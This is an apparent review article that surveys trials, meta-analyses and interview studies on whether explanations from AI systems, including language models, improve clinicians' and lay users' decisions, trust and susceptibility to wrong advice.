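The model multiplies this by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly she responds to its quality. If she starts with no preference among the five drugs, her odds on each are 1 to 4. With μ = 0.73, the advice alone should raise her probability for the recommended drug to 73%. An explanation that doubles the odds would raise it to 84%. It would do the same if the advice were wrong, under the model's assumption that a language model's explanations are equally convincing on average either way.

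The researchers also used each student's change of mind to infer how accurate she thought GPT-4o was. When GPT-4o was right, students with explanations responded as if it were 88% accurate, which the paper emphasises is 15 points too high. But students without explanations responded as if it were 84% accurate, so most of the excess trust was a response to the advice itself, and the explanations added about 4 points.

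Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw GPT-4o's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The researchers report that the probabilities made students more vulnerable to bad explanations, though they had expected them to offer protection. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations made students do 6.6 points worse if they saw probabilities and 3.1 points worse if they didn't. The difference could easily be chance, since each estimate has a standard error of more than 2 points.

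When GPT-4o was wrong, students who saw probabilities with explanations still did better than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation. They put 11.6% on the right drug, compared with 7.3%. Without explanations, the figures were 18.2% and 10.4%. So explanations removed much of the benefit of showing probabilities, but showing both wasn't worse than showing a single confident recommendation.

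Khanna and colleagues predict that better models will make the problem worse because their explanations will be more persuasive. But if students responded the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, the trial's figures imply that the average effect of explanations would improve, to a gain of 5.7 points (0.95 × 6.3 − 0.05 × 4.9). Students would still be less likely to catch the remaining errors than they would be without explanations.

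The paper proposes showing explanations only when the AI is very confident, or only to less competent users. It estimates that either policy would be worth more to health care than always showing explanations to everyone. These estimates were calculated from answers students had already given, and nobody in the trial used a system with either policy. To adopt the second policy, a hospital would also have to identify its less competent doctors and tell them they had been classed that way.

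### Students and misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. In their study, 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students were in three groups of 37. One group received no explanations, one received correct explanations and one received misleading explanations, which often drew a false conclusion from true premises.

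*Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, gives the three groups' scores and the share of wrong answers that matched the answer the misleading text supported. The last column below is calculated using that share.

| Group | Chose the right answer | Chose the wrong answer that the misleading text supported |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 20% |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 23% |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 64% |

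The misleading texts tripled the share of students choosing one particular wrong answer, while the correct texts had little effect. If students simply believed any fluent text, the correct texts should have drawn about as many of them to the right answer. The misleading texts may have had more effect because they pointed more directly to a particular option, or because the right answers were so unfamiliar that even a good explanation didn't make them seem likely. Such questions usually have five options. If these did, students without help did little better than guessing.

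Until someone explains the asymmetry, the trial is stronger evidence that bad explanations do harm than that good ones are useless. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study, who knew more, benefited a good deal from correct explanations when their first choice was wrong.

Correct and misleading explanations both raised students' confidence from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they lost a signal that might have prompted them to ask for help.

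### Why the results differ

The three trials asked different questions, as a comparison of their designs shows.

| Trial | People | Source of the text | AI's accuracy | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 101 radiologists, four groups | GPT-4 | 80% | Standard answer, 75% accurate | +7.2 points |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 students, four groups | GPT-4o | 73% | Same advice without reasons | +3.3 points |
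| Teng and colleagues, correct texts | 111 students, three groups | Prepared AI explanations | 100% | No AI | +2 points (not significant) |
| Teng and colleagues, misleading texts | The same trial | Prepared AI explanations | 0% | No AI | −12 points |

Only Khanna and colleagues isolated the effect of the explanation. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial on Teng and colleagues' trial, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe the trial's control group as having no help from a language model. The harm in that trial is therefore the combined effect of wrong advice and the argument for it. In Khanna and colleagues' trial, wrong advice had already caused most of the harm in the comparison group, so the explanations had less room to add to it.

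The share of wrong advice also affects the overall result. On Teng and colleagues' figures, a mixture of correct and misleading texts would beat no AI only if

A × 2 > (1 − A) × 12,

which requires the AI to be right on more than about 86% of questions. On Khanna and colleagues' figures, explanations improve on bare advice whenever the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. The two thresholds are far apart mainly because one compares explained advice with no AI and the other compares it with the same advice unexplained. Neither allows for people becoming more suspicious as they see more errors. Teng and colleagues' students never saw a mixture, since their texts were always right or always wrong.

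Expertise doesn't fully explain why the radiologists did well and the junior students did badly. Spitzer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern among radiologists with more and less experience. In Khanna and colleagues' trial, the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from explanations when GPT-4o was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, a net loss of about 0.7 points at GPT-4o's accuracy. Less competent students who were overconfident had a net gain of 9.9 points. A student who already knows a lot has less to learn from a correct explanation and more to lose from a wrong one. A specialist might know enough to reject the wrong one, but a trial of students can't test that.

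The format of explanations mattered in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, although they could not fully separate its effect from that of the advice's accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found that format made no measurable difference to diagnostic accuracy when 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with a prototype based on Docus.ai, a commercial medical chatbot. The prototype's explanations appeared as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. Doctors trusted the highlighted text most and took longest with the flowcharts. But they had only three diagnoses to choose from and were right more than 95% of the time, so a better format could hardly have improved their accuracy.

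### Planted errors and a warning light

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

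Physicians who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained them. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

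The trial shows that wrong advice harmed the performance of physicians who had learned to evaluate it. It can't show whether the wording added to the harm, because both groups received recommendations from a language model and neither saw a diagnosis alone. Wrong advice can do great harm even without a written argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. According to the review, it is plausible that fluent text makes this worse, but none of the studies it covered tested this directly.

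The same group then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, displayed as a number and a traffic light. To produce the rating, the researchers averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. According to the trial's abstract, physicians with this "nudge" scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

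The traffic light showed physicians when to be careful without explaining how the model worked, as did the red warning about odd apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment. The light could also differ between patients, unlike the benchmark score. But physicians saw the light and the score together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

The benefit may also be smaller in practice. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, there would be far fewer errors to catch, and a light that turned red too often could lower accuracy. The light also depends on the other models disagreeing with the mistake. They may do so readily when a researcher has inserted the error into ChatGPT's answer, but models trained on similar material may repeat ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the light would then stay green.

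### An AI that comments on the doctor's diagnosis

A language model can also respond to the doctor's own reasoning, which a heat map can't do. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions for this purpose. The doctor and the AI each analysed a case. The system then produced a table showing who had suggested each diagnosis, where they disagreed, and what evidence supported or contradicted each suggestion. The doctor could discuss any of this with the AI.

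Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, took part. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and scored 85%. The other group gave their own analysis first, using conventional resources, and scored 75%. Their score rose to 82% after they saw the AI's analysis and the comparison. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of the physicians who saw its analysis first.

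An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave physicians ordinary access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement over conventional resources. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and unaided physicians scored similarly in both trials. They conclude that the collaborative design produced the gain. This is plausible, but the trials had different participants, and physicians may have become better at using language models between the two. Randomly assigning physicians to the custom system or to ordinary GPT-4 would be a firmer test.

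The trial also does not show what the comparison of views contributed, because physicians received the AI's diagnosis, its reasons, its criticism of their own reasons and a chance to talk all at once. The physicians who went first were their own comparison group, so some of their 7-point gain could have come from taking a second look at the case.

Among physicians who assessed the case first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's contribution and fell in 12. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher still on these decisions. Xu and colleagues recommended that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first so that they would catch more of the AI's errors. But when the AI scores higher than the doctor, seeing its advice early can raise accuracy simply because the doctor defers to it more.

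The order also affected the AI's analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when the physician did. So when the table showed agreement, the AI may only have been repeating what the physician had typed. Physicians could mistake this for independent confirmation, as people in the used-car experiment did with two verdicts from the same model. A designer could prevent the repetition by generating the AI's analysis before giving it the physician's.

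Few trials have tested whether questioning a language model helps, and some people don't question it when they can. Of the 43 physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, 14 typed in only what the procedure required, as did three of the 27 who saw the analysis first. All 14 still changed some of their answers after reading the analysis.

In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model were more accurate than either students without one or the model alone, a result missing from most of this research. But the trial compared AI with no AI, so the students may have benefited from the suggested diagnoses, the model's reasons for them, or both.

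### Length, sources and contradictions

Experiments outside medicine have varied the text more systematically. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people answers to general knowledge questions from language models including GPT-3.5. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

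Length could therefore account for some of the radiologists' willingness to accept step-by-step reasoning, which was three times as long as the standard answer. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the length of the text, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time taken, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its advantage over the standard answer shrank to 2.5. The adjustment can't cleanly separate length from format, because the two were closely linked in that trial. But length alone can't fully explain the advantage, because the ranked lists were even longer and helped less.

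Steyvers and colleagues also rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using more doubtful language for less certain answers. People's confidence then came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which ordinary explanations often fail to achieve. The method depends on the model having a useful internal signal of doubt, and it won't help when the model is confident but wrong.

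Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a language model's responses affected 308 people's reliance on its answers to factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in Khanna and colleagues' trial. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

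Both results fit Fok and Weld's view that people need something they can check. But a developer can't rely on contradictions as a safeguard, since a wrong explanation can be consistent. Misleading texts like those in Teng and colleagues' trial, with true premises and a false conclusion, may give a beginner no sign of the error.

### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots now display some of the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display encourages people to hand over their judgement. Phrases such as "first I identify the relevant variables" resemble a person thinking a problem through, so the system seems able to take over a difficult decision. But people defer to it only if they also believe that it knows more than they do. Most people can think, as the paper points out,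 but nobody would ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. Decades of headlines about machines beating doctors have encouraged people to believe that the system knows more.

Lack and colleagues add that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "evaluating". A doctor may take the summary as a record of how the system reached its answer, but it is a shortened version of a text that may not reflect that process accurately. They conclude that designers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models to explain their answers.

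Lack and colleagues did not test this part of their case in an experiment, and the trials support only some of it. Khanna and colleagues' students deferred more to wrong advice when they saw explanations, but the explanations also made them more accurate overall. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists were no more likely to accept wrong diagnoses with step-by-step text than with the standard answer. Lack and colleagues have better evidence for doubting that users will check what they read. They cite a figure that less than 1% of people click through to the source of a Google AI summary, so the sources that helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment might help less in everyday use.

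## Reviews and meta-analyses: the average effect

Single experiments on explanations often find a difference of two or three percentage points that could be due to chance. A meta-analysis pools many such results into one average, which is more precise than any single result if the experiments tested similar enough questions. Other reviews only count how many studies found a benefit from explanations. Most reviews of clinical research are of this kind, and they make explanations look considerably better than the meta-analyses do.

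To pool results measured on different scales, analysts convert each one into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a group that scores 5 points higher than another has a standardised difference of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Hedges' g is the same measure with a correction for small samples.

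### What the explanation adds to the advice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt to calculate an average effect, and it included only nine articles. Haag included three times as many four years later. Both included only tasks in which people choose between options, and both reported the comparison with no AI separately from the comparison with AI advice alone. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

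| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues (9 articles) | Haag (27 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that the average person given AI advice with an explanation would outscore about 70% of people working alone. A difference of 0.09 means that they would outscore about 54% of people given the advice without an explanation, compared with 50% if the explanation had no effect. Most of the gain evidently comes from the advice, although subtracting one row from the other doesn't give its exact effect because the two rows come from partly different experiments.

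An effect of 0.09 is also very hard to detect. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding it. Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which was large for the field, had about 100 in each condition. We would therefore expect a long run of experiments with no significant result whether explanations help a little or not at all.

Even the small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated the 33 studies in the 27 articles with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Common problems were that researchers didn't report how they had assigned people to groups, excluded more than a tenth of the participants from the analysis, or gave no link to a plan made in advance. The benefit of explanations over AI advice alone grew with the risk of bias:

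- low risk: 0.05 (not significant)
- some concerns: 0.11
- high risk: 0.28

Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk of bias, but leaving them out lowers the average effect of explanations to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it is no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no AI, no studies were at high risk, and those at low risk found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). The benefit of having an AI therefore looks solid, but part of the apparent benefit of adding explanations may come from poor methods.

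No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The differences between the three could easily be chance (p = 0.49), although only the effect of feature attribution was statistically significant. Haag suggests that how well an explanation suits the task matters more than its type. With a counterfactual, the reader has to imagine a different case, which may help someone who is learning how a model behaves but is a distraction in a quick classification. The pooled data can't show whether this idea is right, but Cohen and colleagues' results fit it, since written explanations worked well on questions in words and badly on visual puzzles.

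The average could also be near zero because some explanations help a lot and others do harm. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new experiment would fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so on their data, explanations in a new experiment could do considerable harm or help considerably. Haag's larger dataset suggests that the effects vary less. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, most of the variation beyond chance disappeared and the average stayed at 0.10. Explanations therefore probably had a similar, very small effect in most of these experiments.

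The two meta-analyses include some of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also defined "explanation" differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure as an explanation, while Haag counted advice with a confidence figure as AI-only advice.

Both meta-analyses left out experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, to avoid the effects of practice. The melanoma trials and the ultrasound study used such designs, which researchers often choose when they can recruit only a few specialists. Neither average includes tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as a drug dose or the age of a fetus.

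### Who is stronger, the person or the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On the performance measured, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64). They did worse on the stricter comparison, with whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

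Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and participants' expertise each made no significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may want to focus less on these factors, which have dominated the field. But their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's. Haag compared people who saw an explanation with people in the same experiment who saw only the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results with and without explanations, and many of those results came from different experiments with different tasks and AIs. These differences could easily hide a benefit as small as 0.09.

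The effect did depend on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
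|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90% accuracy, even if they kept all of its right answers. In the hotel review task, they overturned more of the AI's right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in how easily people can check the AI's answer. Someone who knows birds can see from the picture that the AI's label is wrong, while a fake hotel review may contain nothing that would let a reader check. On Fok and Weld's theory, this difference alone could produce the same pattern.

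People also gained the most over working alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = 0.74). The same experiments therefore score very well on augmentation but very badly on synergy. Much medical research now fits this pattern. The AI alone beat the assisted readers in the skin study, the ultrasound study and Spitzer and colleagues' trial with radiologists, and as models improve, doctors will outperform them on fewer tasks.

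Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reached a similar conclusion from 52 clinical studies. AI improved clinicians' performance, but a clinician working with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The benefit was greater when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. Greater deference to a good AI may explain this, as it may in Everett and colleagues' trial.

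In more than 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to the person in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but far from significant. A hospital that wants to do better than its AI does alone might learn more from experiments that divide the work this way than from another comparison of heat maps.

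### Explanations with and without feedback

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They recorded how each experiment worked in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Typically, participants came for a single session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out which of their answers were right.

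This matters for explanations in particular. A radiographer's program might show a heat map with each diagnosis. If she learns the correct diagnosis after each film, she may notice that the hottest patch tends to lie near the edge of the picture when the program is wrong, and she can use that in later cases. Without the correct diagnoses, she has no way of finding out which maps to distrust.

Berger and colleagues therefore split the results by whether participants were told the right answer after each case (outcome feedback). The figures again compare the person and AI working together against whichever did better alone.

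| Conditions with explanations | Results pooled | Synergy (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

In the first row, people given explained advice did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. People given unexplained advice often do too, so the row doesn't show that explanations made people worse. The more interesting result is the difference between the rows, which Berger and colleagues estimate at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. They found no sign that feedback made a difference in conditions without explanations, as one would expect if feedback helps by teaching people how to read explanations.

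But the evidence is thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so it isn't clear that teams given both beat the better of the human or the AI alone. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none randomly assigned participants to get it or not. Researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks or AIs. When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the factors Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, the direction of the result held, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

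One weakness in the data may bias the results in the opposite direction. Most studies reported only average performance over the whole session, which mixes early cases, before anyone had learned much, with later ones. Only three of the ten papers with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews, where people received feedback, only partly fit the idea. Explanations helped people when the AI was wrong but didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy.

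A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and a more cautious abstract. Berger and colleagues now conclude that explanations increase synergy "mainly", rather than "only", when people can learn from feedback, and they call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with doctors. Half could practise on old cases with known diagnoses and learn the answer after each one, while the other half practised on the same cases without the answers. Ordinary clinical work is less suited to learning because feedback can be late or unreliable, which Berger and colleagues warn obstructs learning.

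### Pooled evidence on trust

Explanations and trust are weakly related. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with variation in explainability. They call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by their own scale, where they define weak as 0.1 to 0.3.

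A correlation also can't show that adding an explanation would raise trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so a good general impression of the software could have raised both ratings. And the figure doesn't measure whether the systems deserved the trust.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies. Trust rose with explanations in five, didn't change in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in the other two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

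Counting studies in this way gives them equal weight, whatever their size. The three that found no effect included two, 13 and 223 physicians. Among those that did find an effect, a study of ten physicians counted as much as a survey of 295 in Taiwan, and one study didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. In the Taiwanese survey, physicians were more inclined to trust and use an AI if they found its results explainable, which is again a link between two opinions.

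The vote from the 223 doctors is odd for another reason. It comes from the X-ray research by Gaube and others, in which explanations helped the non-specialists but hardly changed how much anyone trusted the AI. A count of effects on trust treats this as a failure, although better decisions are a good result even without more trust.

### Why clinical reviews look more favourable

The most favourable figures come from medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported an increase. Of the 34 that measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy, 23 (68%) reported an improvement. These results are hard to reconcile with an average benefit of 0.09 without looking at what the studies compared.

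Ud Din and colleagues accepted either AI without explanations or no AI as the baseline. One of the improvements they list comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. Accuracy with the AI and map was therefore 6 percentage points higher than with no AI, but only 0.8 points higher than with the AI's answer alone. That smaller difference was not statistically significant, as they note elsewhere in the review.

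Counting positive studies can make explanations look effective even if they do nothing, when the studies compare explained AI with no AI instead of with unexplained AI. Suppose AI advice improves performance by half a standard deviation and explanations add nothing. Studies comparing explained AI with no AI, with 64 people in each group, would find a significant positive result about 80% of the time, and a reviewer who counted those results would report that explanations worked in about four out of five studies.

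Small samples distort the count further. The median study in the imaging review had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly for this reason. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant, ten times Haag's average for explanations. If the true effect is as small as that average, any study of this size that finds a significant benefit has greatly overestimated it. Testing the same clinicians under both conditions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it reintroduces practice effects. Studies with disappointing results may also stay unpublished, though Haag tested for this and found no sign of it among the experiments in that meta-analysis.

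Some questionnaires are worded in a way that makes a favourable answer likely. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the wording that researchers used to measure trust. One study asked participants whether they agreed that "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". Another used the statement "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results", which asks participants to agree both that they trust the system and that the interpretations are the reason. Polite clinicians will tend to agree with such statements, so a study can report that explanations increase trust without having a comparison group.

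*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that across 31 studies, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians each, explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence. But the explanations also frequently added to clinicians' mental workload and often didn't match how they reason.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 86% of which reported favourable results for people working with AI. They warn against treating this figure as an estimate of how well such teams work, because the outcomes ranged from accuracy to whether staff liked the software, and 54 of the studies never directly compared people with and without AI. Of the 53 studies on explanations and displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported drawbacks, so at least seven reported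 both. Only six of the 57 studies that measured trust checked whether people's trust matched how good the AI was.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also counted studies, but included only those with at least 30 health professionals and looked for the effect of the explanation itself. Among these studies, favourable results were no longer the majority.

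| Review | Studies reporting more trust or similar attitudes | Studies reporting better performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 5 of 10 | Not counted |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 24 of 33 | 23 of 34 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 5 of 13 |

Of the other eight performance studies in the last row, six found no effect and two found that explanations made clinicians perform worse. The reviews differ in scope as well as sample size, since Jackson and colleagues also included written cases and heart tracings. Still, their count is close to what one would expect from Haag's average. This suggests that the clinical reviews and the pooled experiments differ more because of how researchers ran and counted the studies than because explanations especially help doctors.

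Counting the studies that found higher or lower trust also doesn't show whether the change was warranted. In Jackson and colleagues' review, three studies found that explanations lowered trust or similar attitudes. Some of that drop occurred when the AI's advice was wrong, which is when doctors should trust it less. Three other studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

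The reviews also disagree about which explanations to prefer. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations, in which they include counterfactuals, improve clinicians' decisions more than heat maps do. Their strongest evidence is a randomised study of 118 people, in which counterfactual images beat two kinds of saliency map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and those outcomes don't measure accuracy. The studies they cite for better decisions had 10 and 16 clinicians. Haag's larger pool does not support the ranking, but it contains few of the designs clinicians usually take part in, so the question is still open.

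Only six of the 51 imaging studies set out to test whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, one found no effect, one had mixed results and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time when it had misclassified an image. One of the two successful designs showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other, much like Miller's proposal, set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis, so neither simply attached a reason to the AI's answer.

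## Interviews and observation: explanations in hospitals and public agencies

Most of the experiments behind these averages lasted a single session. Other researchers have interviewed or observed professionals to learn how they use AI over months of ordinary work, when they are short of time and accountable for their mistakes. But in the recent interview studies, clinicians saw explanations on prototypes, and the systems in the best-known hospital observations gave no reasons for their output. There is very little evidence about what happens when a system in daily use explains its output.

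One cause may be that few such systems provide explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals, only 27.5% of whom received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

### What clinicians want explanations for

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The providers had tried a mock-up that showed the risk that a patient's treatment would fail to control the virus, with a LIME explanation. One clinician said they would probably open the explanation only if the AI's rating differed from their own. That would save time, but a clinician who did this would miss the explanation whenever they and the AI made the same mistake.

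Others wanted the explanation to help them decide what to do. One said a patient's viral load already showed the risk, so another risk estimate added little. But if the AI attributed part of the risk to homelessness, this clinician could ask a social worker to look for housing. Housing might well help, but the attribution doesn't show how much, as with the patient on oxygen. Another clinician wanted to know the date of each entry. A record of injected drug use from 2022 may be out of date, but a faithful explanation would still list it.

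Haas and colleagues showed 15 German professionals, mostly cardiologists, three explanations of one heart-failure prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a set of counterfactuals and a short if-then rule. Twelve preferred the bar chart, and many found the rule too obvious to be useful. Six misread the counterfactuals, which were three alternative scenarios, as a series of measurements over time, although the researchers had introduced each format beforehand. One cardiologist worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt an inappropriate transfusion.

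Four participants thought the SHAP chart would be useful in conversations with patients, and three thought so for conversations with colleagues. Using the chart to justify a decision could make the decision easier to defend without improving it. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), a junior doctor expected AI tools to become "bargaining chips" between staff, because people trust figures on a screen more than a colleague's intuition.

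Clinicians also want to know when a tool is likely to fail. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists tried a model that used patients' questionnaires to suggest one of four treatments. They valued plots showing how uncertain the model was, and lists of the features for and against each suggestion. They would rely on it only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview, and they wanted continuing data on its performance, which an explanation of one prediction can't provide.

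### Two explanations for one alert

Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians react when explanation methods disagree, as technical tests had shown they often do. They interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that set off the alarm, but none of the other method's three factors did. For a second patient, both methods identified the right sign but ranked it differently.

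The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much. Most would treat the alert as a prompt to review the patient, whichever explanation they saw, and six said that accurate predictions mattered more than accurate explanations. That is reasonable when an alert only has to bring someone to the bedside, but less so if the reason for the alert determines the treatment. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

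The researchers had chosen only patients for whom the alert was correct, so the clinicians never had to spot a false alarm, which is when a misleading explanation could do the most harm.

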